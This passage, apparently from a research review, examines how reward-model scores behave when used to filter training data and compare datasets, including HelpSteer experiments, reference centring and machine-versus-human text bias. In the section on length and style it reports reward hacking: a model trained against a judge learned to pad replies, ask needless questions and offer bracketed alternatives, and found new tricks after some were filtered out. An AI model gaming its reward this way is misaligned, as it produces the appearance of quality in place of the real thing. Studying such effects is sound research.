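In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once without the seven criteria. The AlpacaEval result rose to 16.2%, compared with 19.5% with the criteria. More than half of the improvement over the original data therefore came from general rewriting by a strong model.

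ArmoRM had selected the prompts to rewrite and labelled the preferred replies, so the researchers repeated the training with labels from one of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward models. With direct preference optimisation, rewriting raised the AlpacaEval result from 11.7% to 13.9%, a much smaller gain than with ArmoRM's labels, and slightly lowered the MT-Bench win rate. Across two training methods, 8 of 12 measures improved. Rewriting can therefore help with labels from another reward model, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which model supplies them.

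### When filtering by score improves the trained model

A fair test of filtering compares the filtered data with a random subset of the same size. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found that models trained on half of a dataset often did about as well as those trained on all of it, even when the half was random. Random selection also matched or beat many methods that chose examples by difficulty. Difficulty is different from reply quality, but if a filtered dataset performs as well as the full one, that is not evidence that the selection scores worked.

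*ToolRM* (2025) includes this control for conversations in which a model calls software tools. A model trained on 16,000 examples averaged 61.0% accuracy. Training on a random half lowered this to 58.4%, but training on the highest-scoring half raised it to 62.5%. The reward model had not been trained on any of these data sources. This is good evidence that filtering by reward can improve a trained model, at least when the reward model specialises in the task.

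Two other studies found that score-based selection beat random selection. In *The Harder The Better* (2025), models trained on 2,600 random examples from Alpaca's training data did better than models trained on all of it, and models trained on 2,600 examples from a subset that a language-model judge had rated highly did better still. *Less is More* (2026) selected training examples for summarising scientific papers with AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source. The selected data beat random data at every size tested, although AlignScore was also one of the measures used to grade the results. Training on the full 100,000 examples gave the best result on a separate measure of overall quality.

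These successes all came from training a model to imitate replies, where a bad reply gives the model a bad example to copy. Lee and colleagues filtered data for preference training, which also needs examples of replies the model should avoid. Bad replies were useful to BlenderBot in the same way. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found that performance fell sharply when the researchers kept only the 10% of preference pairs with the largest score gaps, which suggests that some of the pairs with smaller gaps are worth keeping. The difference in training method may explain why filtering helped in some studies and hurt in Lee and colleagues' study, but none of these experiments applied the same filter to both kinds of training.

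## Selecting replies across different prompts in HelpSteer

When developers filter a dataset by reward, they compare each reply with the replies to every other prompt. This works only if scores are comparable across prompts, and the same is true of comparing two datasets by their average scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed *Poolwise* to test whether scores are comparable in this way. Their procedure pools the replies to many prompts, keeps those with the highest scores, and checks how highly people rated them.

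The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset of replies written by a language model and rated by contractors. *HelpSteer* (2023) lists five rated qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Poolwise uses the helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4, for 378 prompts with four replies each. A reward model scores all 1,512 replies, and the researchers keep the top 30% (454 replies) across all prompts, so the number kept for any one prompt can range from zero to four.

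Replies chosen at random have an average rating of 2.83. Choosing by the human ratings gives 3.73, which no reward model could realistically reach, because only one person rated each reply and sorting by rating favours replies that happened to get a generous rater. The six main reward models selected replies with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, about 40% to 55% of the way from 2.83 to 3.73. If their scores had contained large prompt offsets unrelated to quality, the models would have kept or dropped whole prompts almost at random, which would have pulled these averages towards 2.83.

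ArmoRM and DPA, the two models documented as trained on HelpSteer, had the two highest results, so familiarity with the data may have helped them. The Tulu 3 model, the only one documented as trained on neither dataset, had the lowest result, 3.20, which is still far above random choice.

Some of this gain comes from choosing well among the replies to each prompt, which does not require scores to be comparable across prompts. But comparing scores across prompts also improved the selection. On half of the prompts, keeping ArmoRM's top-scoring reply to each prompt gave an average rating of 3.24. Keeping the top-scoring 30% of replies to these prompts, regardless of prompt, gave 3.40, even though it kept slightly more replies.

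### Subtracting a reference score

A stronger test removes only the prompt-level part of the score. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small chatbots write six replies each, scored these twelve reference replies, and subtracted their mean score from the score of every HelpSteer reply to that prompt. This step, called reference centring, cannot change the ranking of replies to the same prompt, so it affects only which prompts the kept replies come from.

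Centring each prompt's scores can rank a reply to a hard prompt above a higher-scoring reply to an easy one, as Baheti and colleagues' advantage filter can. This corrects an error if the hard prompt's low scores come from an arbitrary offset, but it discards real information about quality if the scores are low because chatbots answer that prompt badly.

The human ratings point to the second explanation. Centring lowered the average rating of the kept replies for all six reward models:

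| Reward model | Raw scores | Centred scores | Replies exchanged | Rating of replies added | Rating of replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| URM 8B | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 |
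| DPA 7B | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 |

The losses range from 0.07 to 0.33 points, and none is likely to be due to chance. Each loss equals the share of replies exchanged times the difference in rating between those added and those removed. For the first Skywork model, that is 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33. Centring also lowered the ratings when the researchers kept from 10% to 70% of the replies, and when they used two Claude models as judges instead of reward models.

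Subtracting only part of the reference mean did not help either. The researchers tried fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, choosing the best fraction on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The best fraction was 0 every time, except for one half with the Tulu 3 model, where it was 0.1.

Human raters might be more generous on some prompts than others, and reward models might have learned the same pattern. Results on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check without human raters, such as a word limit, make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Centring lowered the share of kept replies that passed the strict version of the check by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On a third dataset, of news summaries, centring lowered the amount of key content in the kept summaries for five of the six models, although the drop was clear for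 only four.

The useful information in the rewards seems to come from scoring each reply together with its prompt. On HelpSteer, a prompt's mean reward had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with its mean human rating. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15. If the correlation had come from the general polish of the replies, it would have remained, because the replies were the same.

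The size of the loss from centring depends on which chatbot writes the reference replies. The reference replies in the main test were two to three times as long as HelpSteer's, and six replies from a third chatbot caused a smaller loss than six from either of the original two. The mean score of the reference replies therefore reflects the prompt offset, the difficulty of the prompt and the abilities of the chatbot that wrote them.

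Raw scores also left a lot of room for improvement. Keeping a reward model's ranking within each prompt but using the human ratings to decide how many replies to take from each one would raise the average rating of the selected replies by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06. Noise in the ratings inflates these figures, but most of the possible improvement clearly lies in comparing replies across prompts.

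### Score differences missing from the human ratings

The between-prompt variance share, or the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts, was higher for reward models than for human ratings on both datasets:

| | Human helpfulness ratings | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

The HelpSteer range covers 18 reward models and judges, and the HelpSteer2 range covers the six main reward models. The slightly negative figure is an estimate of a share close to zero.

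Noise in the human ratings may explain much of the mismatch on HelpSteer. Errors in single ratings add variation within prompts, which lowers the share of variation that lies between prompts. Correcting for this raises that share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the raters were. The same correction cannot reduce the mismatch on HelpSteer2, where the average human rating was about the same from prompt to prompt.

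The training method accounts for some of the reward models' excess on HelpSteer2. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with identical settings, one on HelpSteer2's ratings and the other on its preference pairs. The share on HelpSteer2 was 0.33 for the version trained on ratings and 0.41 for the version trained on pairs. Training on ratings lowered the share, as the algebra predicts, but did not bring it near zero.

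A high share is not necessarily a fault, because multiplying every prompt's offset could raise the share while making selection better or worse, depending on whether the offsets follow quality. In a comparison of nine scorers on HelpSteer, the one with the lowest share did not select the best replies. The share measures how much of an average could depend on the choice of prompts, and human ratings are needed to determine whether that part is justified.

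Average rewards can differ between longer and shorter prompts even when human ratings barely do. The researchers divided HelpSteer2's 356 single-turn validation prompts into a longer and a shorter half. All 17 reward models and judges they tested gave lower average rewards to replies to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by 0.05 standard deviations, which is within the range of chance. For 10 of the 17, the reward gap exceeded the human-rating gap by more than chance would explain. Splitting the prompts by topic instead changed average rewards by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

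### Cut-offs that keep a different share

A developer might choose a reward cut-off on one dataset and apply it to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off that kept 30% of the replies in one half of HelpSteer. It kept 26% to 35% of the replies in the other half. On HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six reward models and about 32% for the sixth.

The higher pass rate on HelpSteer2 does not by itself show that the scores are wrong. For those five models, the replies kept from HelpSteer2 had average human ratings within about 0.13 points of those kept from the half of HelpSteer where the researchers set the cut-off. HelpSteer2 may contain more replies that deserve to pass, since its ratings are more spread out and slightly higher on average. However, the share of kept replies rated below 2 rose from at most 3% to between 3% and 9%. A cut-off chosen on one dataset does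 not predict how much of another dataset it will keep.

### Why HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 can differ

Nvidia built both datasets and used similar rating guidelines, but Wang and colleagues changed almost everything else for HelpSteer2:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to each prompt | Four, from one 43-billion-parameter model | Two, always from different sources |
| Raters for each reply | One | At least three |
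| Source of prompts | Business tasks, often with a document to work from | Mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| Average prompt length | 2,492 characters | 713 characters |
| Average reply length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Average helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |

The source of the replies could explain why human ratings vary between prompts in HelpSteer and not in HelpSteer2. If one model writes all four replies to a prompt and cannot do the task, all four will probably be poor. If two models each write one reply, the stronger may succeed where the weaker fails, so ratings vary more within the prompt. But the source of the replies cannot explain why reward models and people disagree on HelpSteer2, because both judged the same replies.

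In HelpSteer2, a reply's rating may depend partly on the other reply to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the two replies one after the other so that the ratings would reflect the difference between them. An annotator who has just read a weak reply may rate the next one higher by contrast. The two ratings for a prompt had a correlation of −0.08 in the training data, although differences in prompt difficulty should have made it positive. Pairing strong models with weak ones could also produce a small negative correlation, so this evidence is only suggestive.

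Sequential rating did not remove every difference between prompts. The same annotators' complexity ratings had a between-prompt share of 0.64 in the training data. Complexity depends heavily on the question, but the guidelines define helpfulness relative to the question. In the version Wang and colleagues published, a reply gets a 4 if it is completely in line with the spirit of the request and a 0 if it missed the essence of what the user wanted. A modest answer to a trivial question and an excellent answer to a difficult one can therefore both get a 4.

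HelpSteer2's near-zero share may therefore partly reflect how people gave the ratings, which makes it weaker evidence against the reward models than it first appears. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate the effects of reply source, raters and rating procedure. Having new annotators rate HelpSteer2 replies without seeing the other reply to the same prompt would show how much the procedure matters.

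### Training with correct, permuted and omitted means

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models on HelpSteer's ratings in three ways to find out whether a reward model can learn better comparisons across prompts. All three taught the model the differences between the four replies to each of 5,239 prompts. The first also taught it each prompt's correct mean rating, the second used the mean rating of another prompt chosen at random, and the third left the mean out of the loss.

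The researchers ran each version with five random seeds and tested it on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping the top 30% of replies. Choosing replies at random would have given an average rating of 2.85.

| Mean rating used in training | 0.6B: rating of kept replies | 0.6B: pair accuracy (%) | 1.7B: rating of kept replies | 1.7B: pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4 | 3.35 | 75.3 |
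| Permuted | 3.18 | 73.7 | 3.23 | 74.7 |
| Omitted | 3.20 | 74.2 | 3.23 | 76.1 |

The version without means had the highest pair accuracy at both sizes, but the replies it selected were rated about 0.1 points lower than those selected by the version with correct means. The difference was in the same direction for every seed. Someone who chose among these models by pair accuracy would have picked the wrong one for filtering.

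Even without means, the larger model improved on random choice by about three quarters as much as the correct version did. Some of this improvement comes from ranking replies well within prompts. The rest may come from the bias towards a common scale that Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggested.

These models were trained and tested on ratings from the same project, so they could have learned the raters' habits from the correct means as well as the quality of the replies. A second experiment reduces this concern. The researchers trained 1.7B models on HelpSteer2 and tested them on HelpSteer, which had different raters. The model with correct means again selected better replies than the one with permuted means (3.22 against 3.14). A model trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss reached only 3.04, although its pair accuracy was just over one percentage point below that of the model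 with correct means.

Better selection has not yet led to a better chatbot. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose two training sets from the same pool, one by raw score and one by centred score, and trained a 1.7B chatbot on each. The sets shared fewer than half their examples. Both chatbots won 50% to 51% of comparisons against the starting model, and judges showed no preference between them. Training had so little effect that the experiment was unlikely to show a difference between the sets. The judges were also unreliable. In one version of the experiment, each judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for at most 27% of prompts. The result leaves open whether choosing by raw score helps a chatbot.

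### A reward model trained for comparable scores

In Poolwise, WildReward selected replies with an average rating of 3.24 and lost 0.17 points after centring. Both figures are within the range of the six main models, although WildReward should have an advantage in this kind of selection because it learned from users' reactions to single replies and beat models trained on pairs at comparing replies across conversations.

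Peng and colleagues tested against the reactions of chatbot users, while HelpSteer has ratings from contractors following guidelines. A model can learn a consistent scale for users' satisfaction without matching contractors' judgments of helpfulness. WildReward was also worse than ArmoRM at ranking replies to the same prompt in the original RewardBench (86.0% against 90.4%), which may have offset any advantage it had across prompts.

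Users' reactions can also add prompt-level bias. People who ask for something a chatbot should refuse often respond angrily to a correct refusal. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 labels based on such reactions among 186,000. Without the correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on tests where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. The uncorrected model would have scored a dataset with many sensitive requests lower for handling them properly.

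### Judges that look good overall

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied the reverse problem, in which scores follow differences between prompts but are poor for choosing among replies to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all replies, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores lowered the correlation to 0.27.

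Choosing the reply that GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. That reply was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ties were a large part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in two thirds of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two replies directly, it captured 61% of the possible improvement on those pairs, but direct comparisons did worse than separate scores in small tests with four replies.

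Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given these shares, prompt means account for about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47, and GPT-5's mean score for a prompt had a correlation of about 0.53 with the mean reference score. This part of the correlation matters most for a dataset average but is useless for best-of-n sampling, which compares replies to the same prompt.

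Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and for all of them the correlation within prompts was lower than the overall one. Adding a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making it any better at choosing among the original four. A high correlation on a dataset with some obviously bad replies is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do on a carefully curated one.

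The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, and a high share of their variation is between prompts partly because the replies all came from closely related Llama models. Landesberg considers overall correlation suitable for comparing chatbots on average across many prompts. Such comparisons are safest when every chatbot answers the same prompts, but two datasets rarely have the same prompts.

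### Comparing two dataset averages

Random errors in the offsets mostly cancel in an average over many prompts, but errors linked to something that differs between the datasets, such as prompt length, do not. The constructed gap of 0.36 between the training and held-out averages is 0.24 of the standard deviation of 1.5. Several of the reward models in Poolwise produced a gap at least that large, in standard deviations, between replies to long and short prompts, although people rated the two groups about equally.

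Conversation length adds to the problem. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski included multi-turn prompts, replies to the longer half scored 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations lower, while human ratings still differed by only 0.06. When they rescored the final replies in multi-turn conversations using only the last user message, the scores changed by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. Researchers therefore need to give the reward model the same amount of history in both datasets.

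The closest test of whether average rewards can be compared across different prompts used five small chatbots. The researchers gave each chatbot one of four sets of prompts, which differed in length or topic, and ranked the chatbots by average reward. They did this for 20 assignments of prompt sets to chatbots and compared each ranking with the one the same reward model gave when every chatbot answered all the prompts. For 4 of the 12 reward models, the ranking never changed. For 7 others, it changed in 7 to 12 of the 20 assignments. Whether the ranking holds when chatbots answer different prompts therefore depends heavily on the reward model, and researchers can run the same check on the one they plan to use.

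Subtracting a reference chatbot's score did not clearly make those rankings more accurate, and it changes what the average measures. The raw average better shows which dataset has more helpful replies overall, if the prompt-level part of the score tracks quality. The centred average measures how well the writers did compared with a particular chatbot on the same prompts. If a gap between datasets disappears after centring, it may have come from arbitrary offsets in the scores, or one dataset may really have had better replies because its prompts were easier to answer well. Human ratings of a sample from each dataset can distinguish these cases, as long as raters judge each reply on its own rather than against another reply to the same prompt.

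## Why reward models often score machine text above human text

Several studies have found that reward models tend to score chatbots' text above human text. Average rewards can therefore differ between two datasets just because language models wrote more of the replies in one of them. Some reward models do not have this tendency, and the higher score for machine text is sometimes correct.

### Detecting machine text by its reward

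Developers train chatbots to write text that people prefer, so a high reward-model score might indicate that a chatbot wrote the text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) tested this idea in *ReMoDetect* with OpenAssistant's small DeBERTa reward model. Their main measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 50% means that neither kind tends to score higher.

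The reward model scored GPT-4's short stories above people's 92.8% of the time. The average across stories, news and biomedical writing was 79.0%, which implies an average of about 72% for the last two. The model was poor at detecting individual machine texts, catching 16.7% of GPT-4's at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. But a tendency too weak to identify a single text can still shift the average score of thousands.

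Lee and colleagues found the same tendency when they scored stories with three other reward models, built on Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The larger Gemma model separated human and machine stories better than the smaller one. With the DeBERTa model, the separation was clearer for essays and stories than for biomedical writing. The researchers suggest that chatbots get more preference training on everyday text than on expert text. Biomedical papers are also formal and carefully edited, so the human writing may be closer to a chatbot's style.

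To build a better detector, the researchers trained the DeBERTa model further on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, marking ChatGPT's answer as preferred. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human answer, and trained the model to score these mixed texts between the human and ChatGPT answers. The average AUROC for GPT-4's text rose from 79.0% to 97.9%. Because this model was trained to score machine text above human text, the higher figure is not evidence about ordinary reward models.

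The finished detector also recognised text from a version of the open language model OLMo that had no preference training, with an AUROC of 94% to 99% depending on the kind of text. Preference training therefore cannot be the only thing that makes machine text detectable. The detector probably also learned the general style of chatbot answers.

A newer detector does without a separate reward model. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, compared the probabilities that two language models give to a text y. One is a chatbot, and the other is the base model from which its developers made it:

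r(y) = log [P(y under the chatbot) / P(y under the base model)]

The implicit reward is the logarithm of the probability the chatbot gives a text divided by the probability the base model gives it. If the chatbot's probability is eight times higher, the reward is log 8, or about 2.1. The formula comes from the theory behind direct preference optimisation, which treats a chatbot as the optimal result of training on some reward and works backwards to find that reward. The full formula also includes an unknown amount that depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues score every text without a prompt, so this amount is the same for all texts and does not affect comparisons between them, but the score also cannot depend on whether a reply answers the question.

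On DetectRL, a benchmark with text from four older chatbots, the implicit reward averaged 91.8% with a pair of small Llama models, compared with 85.9% for ReMoDetect. These averages combine AUROC with F1, a measure of how well a detector labels single texts. With a pair of Gemma models, the implicit reward averaged only 77.1%, so the method depends heavily on which models supply the probabilities. By construction, a high implicit reward means that a text is more typical of a chatbot than of a base model, so it does not measure writing quality, although the two may go together.

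The same study also tested ordinary reward models. The DeBERTa model scored the four chatbots' text above human text 70.4% of the time, but two newer reward models from a series called GRM did so only 50.6% and 46.2% of the time. The first had almost no preference, and the second slightly favoured human text. Because the tendency varies between models, researchers have to measure it in the model they use, on the kind of text they plan to score, rather than assume that the model favours machine text or apply a standard correction.

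### Whether the machine text is better

People sometimes prefer machine text, as they did with the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study, and a reward model that scores it higher in those cases is correct. Examples where people prefer the human text are a better test of bias.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes comparisons of human and machine text. Each of its 1,133 items has a story prompt and four stories, and a reward model gets credit if it scores the preferred story highest. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In 509 items, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the other three. Language models wrote all four stories in the remaining 624.

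Existing reward models did much worse on items with a human story. A language model prompted to rate stories chose correctly in 94% of the machine-only items but 54% of the items with a human story. The accuracies below for trained reward models cover both kinds of item, so their accuracy on items with a human story was lower.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all items (%) |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 49.7 |
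| Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 32.7 |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 21.3 |
| QRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 |

QRM's accuracy was so far below chance that it must have consistently given higher scores to the stories that the benchmark labels as worse. Skywork models are at or near the top of several general benchmarks, so high accuracy on assistant replies evidently does not carry over to fiction.

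Xia and colleagues' labelling method probably exaggerates the bias. They removed very short human stories, presumed that the rest were better than the machine stories, and asked annotators only to confirm this. They then dropped the 91 of 600 items where the annotators were unsure. A blind ranking might have favoured the machine story more often. For the machine-only items, four language models voted on the labels, and people then checked the results or replaced them where the models disagreed strongly. This probably made it easier for another language model to agree with the labels.

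Xia and colleagues also cite earlier work in which machine stories were three to ten times less likely than professional authors' stories to pass an expert evaluation. But the human stories in the benchmark come from an online writing forum, and most of the writers are probably amateurs. The results are decent evidence that reward models undervalue some good human stories, but the 40-point difference for the prompted judge is a poor estimate of how much they do so.

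### What the training pairs contain

A reward model's preference between human and machine text can reverse when only its training pairs change. The clearest example is DialogRPT, the family of Reddit models that Baheti and colleagues used for their engagement and upvote scores. Gao and colleagues started every version from the same dialogue model, DialoGPT, but trained them on different kinds of pairs. About 88 million of the 133 million pairs compare two human comments. The researchers then measured how often each version scored a human reply above one from DialoGPT.

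| What the preferred reply had in training | Human reply scored higher (%) |
|---|---|
| More direct replies than another human comment | 64.4 |
| A longer conversation after it | 64.7 |
| More net upvotes | 66.7 |
| A real link to the conversation, against a random comment | 41.3 |
| The same, plus pairs of human and generated replies | 88.0 |

The first three versions were not trained on generated replies, but they still favoured the human ones. They had learned that bland comments such as "lol" and "awesome" attract little response, and DialoGPT's replies were often like this. The fourth version had only learned to tell relevant replies from random ones. DialoGPT's replies stayed close to the topic, so this version scored them above the human replies 59% of the time.

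DialoGPT is a weak model by current standards. Its developers trained it to imitate Reddit comments and did not train it on preferences. The human replies were also probably better than average, because Gao and colleagues chose highly rated ones for this comparison's training pairs. The experiment is good evidence that training data can determine whether human or machine text scores higher, but it does not show that DialogRPT would score human replies above those of a recent chatbot.

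Many newer preference datasets, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, contain only replies from language models. A reward model trained on them gets no examples of a person's reply beating a chatbot's. It therefore scores human text by whatever separated good chatbot replies from bad ones, which may include thoroughness, politeness and tidy formatting. A person's short, informal answer can be correct but lack all three.

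Adding human text to the training data does not always solve the problem. Xia and colleagues first trained a reward model on pairs in which a human-written story was ranked above a machine-written one. It scored below 30% on their benchmark, barely better than guessing. They suspect that it learned to recognise superficial differences in language instead of judging the stories.

The final training set has about 100,000 pairs, many of which make that shortcut less useful. In about 6,000 pairs, people wrote both stories, and the preferred one had more readers. In about 30,000, a language model was used to damage a human story, for example by changing only the ending. In another 10,000, language models wrote both stories, but the model that wrote the preferred one had access to a human version. The best reward model trained on this data reached 75.0%. It did well on items with a human story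 but less well on machine-only ones.

A reward model's base model has a smaller effect on its scores. In an appendix to their RewardBench 2 paper, Malik and colleagues compared how reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked eight chatbots' replies to 977 prompts. Each group ranked replies from its own base model, or from close relatives of it, slightly higher than the other groups did. Every group ranked the same replies, so differences in reply quality cannot explain this. The difference remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

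The result from Malik and colleagues matters for comparing machine-written datasets. For example, Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-based scorers on SmolTalk, much of which a Llama model had written. The result does not show how a base model affects comparisons between human and machine text, because Malik and colleagues included no human text.

### Length and style

Chatbots often write longer and more structured replies than people do in conversation, and many reward models favour both length and structure. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot to give long answers to open-ended questions. They trained one version with a GRM reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and another with PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on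 human quality ratings to compare each answer with a reference answer.

| Chatbot | Average length (words) | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | People's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 194 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Trained with GRM | 710 | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| Trained with PrefBERT | 258 | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 rated the two trained chatbots almost equally, but people rated the GRM-trained one below the original. The GRM rewards rose with length during training, and by the 60th step that chatbot was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Some answers were probably cut off, and the annotators complained about missing content as well as wordiness, so the low ratings may not come from length alone.

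The annotators, four of the paper's authors, rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the chatbots' names. They had developed PrefBERT and could probably recognise a 710-word answer, so their ratings may be biased. Independent ratings would be better evidence, but a drop of 0.66 points on a five-point scale is large enough that its direction is probably right.

The GRM model in this experiment appears to be the one that slightly favoured human text in Liu and colleagues' tests. A reward model can therefore favour long answers without favouring machine text overall. Reinforcement learning amplifies such a bias to an extreme. Scoring an existing dataset does not change the replies, but the bias still raises the scores of longer ones.

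Formatting is harder to classify as a bias. The share of the chatbot's answers that used headings, lists or similar markup rose from 29% before training to 67% after training with GRM and 81% with PrefBERT, and the annotators often found the structured answers easier to read. A reward model that favours lists may measure quality well in technical explanations but poorly in chats between friends.

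Correcting one bias can also leave room for another. Gandhi and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to predict human dialogue with a language model as the judge. The model learned to raise its score in several ways:

- writing very long replies
- repeating details from the conversation
- asking needless questions
- offering several alternative replies in brackets

The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model then found others. They observed this during development, not in a controlled experiment. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was too expensive to use for training.

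Something similar may have happened to Xia and colleagues' story model. The stories it chose had more very short and very long sentences than the correct stories, and scored 11.8% higher on a statistical measure of such extremes. ArmoRM's choices scored 23.6% lower than the correct stories on the same measure. Training on human stories may have replaced a preference for sentences of similar length with a preference for sentences of more varied length. A researcher who adjusts an average for length should therefore recheck other features of style afterwards.

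### Good assistants and natural conversation

A reply can be good for an assistant but unlike anything a person would say. In one conversation from Gandhi and colleagues' study, someone still hopes their runaway cat will return. The real reply shares the hope and asks whether the person will ever get another pet. A chatbot might list ways to find a lost cat. The list would be more useful to someone who had asked for help, but odd in this conversation. A reward model trained to judge assistants would probably score the list higher than the real reply.

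Gandhi and colleagues' judge rated how well a prediction matched the real reply in meaning and information, not how helpful it was. The researchers also considered scoring style and intention, but left both out because even Claude Opus 4.5's ratings correlated poorly with human ratings, at about 0.35. A long, fussy reply could therefore score well if it covered the right content.

The judge-trained models won no comparisons with real replies, but a model trained without a judge won 49.75%. This model reasoned privately before each reply, and its reward was the probability it then assigned to the person's actual words. Annotators chose the more natural and appropriate reply, so this result does not show that the model would be a good assistant.

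Sounding human was a useful sign of a reply's quality when chatbots were worse. Gao and colleagues had people choose between machine-generated replies in about 1,000 pairs. Their models of Reddit feedback predicted 62.9% of these choices, and adding a score for how human each reply sounded raised this to 79.2%. Many of the weaker replies presumably failed in ways that no person would. Current chatbots make fewer such mistakes, and much of the difference between their replies and people's is now in length, formatting and tone. FaithDial's human replies, which scored below the models', may also have lost points for their conversational wording.

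### When one part of a dataset has more machine text

The ReMoDetect figures give a rough idea of how much authorship could change an average. If human and machine scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 79% means that machine text scores about 1.14 standard deviations higher. With the standard deviation of 1.5 used earlier, that is 1.7 points. Suppose that language models wrote 10% of the training replies and 31% of the held-out replies. The held-out average would then be higher by

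(0.31 − 0.10) × 1.7 = 0.36

This equals the whole gap in the constructed example, and it would appear even if the people in both parts wrote equally well. With the GRM model that favoured human text 54% of the time, the same difference in authorship would lower the held-out average by about 0.04. The figures come from stories, articles and other longer texts, so the effect in conversations could be larger or smaller.

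Machine editing can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues' implicit reward was higher for machine text than for back-translated human text (translated into another language and back) 95.5% of the time. It was higher for machine text than for human text polished by a language model only 85.4% of the time, so polishing seems to have brought the human text closer to a chatbot's. They do not report separate results for polished text with ordinary reward models. But if contractors used a chatbot to tidy up only the held-out replies, the average score of those replies might rise even if their content stayed the same.

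Whether the higher average score for machine text is desirable depends on the dataset's purpose. Clear, thorough machine-written replies may be good examples for an assistant, but they make a dataset less accurate if it is meant to represent how people talk, however high they score. Human ratings need to match the purpose too, because people rating helpfulness could prefer machine-written replies that don't belong in a dataset of human conversation.

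If a dataset records who wrote each reply, as OpenAssistant does for its synthetic messages, researchers can average the scores of human and machine replies separately. Otherwise, they could use a detector, but one based on reward scores would tend to mistake the highest-scoring human replies for machine text. Removing those replies would make the average human score too low.
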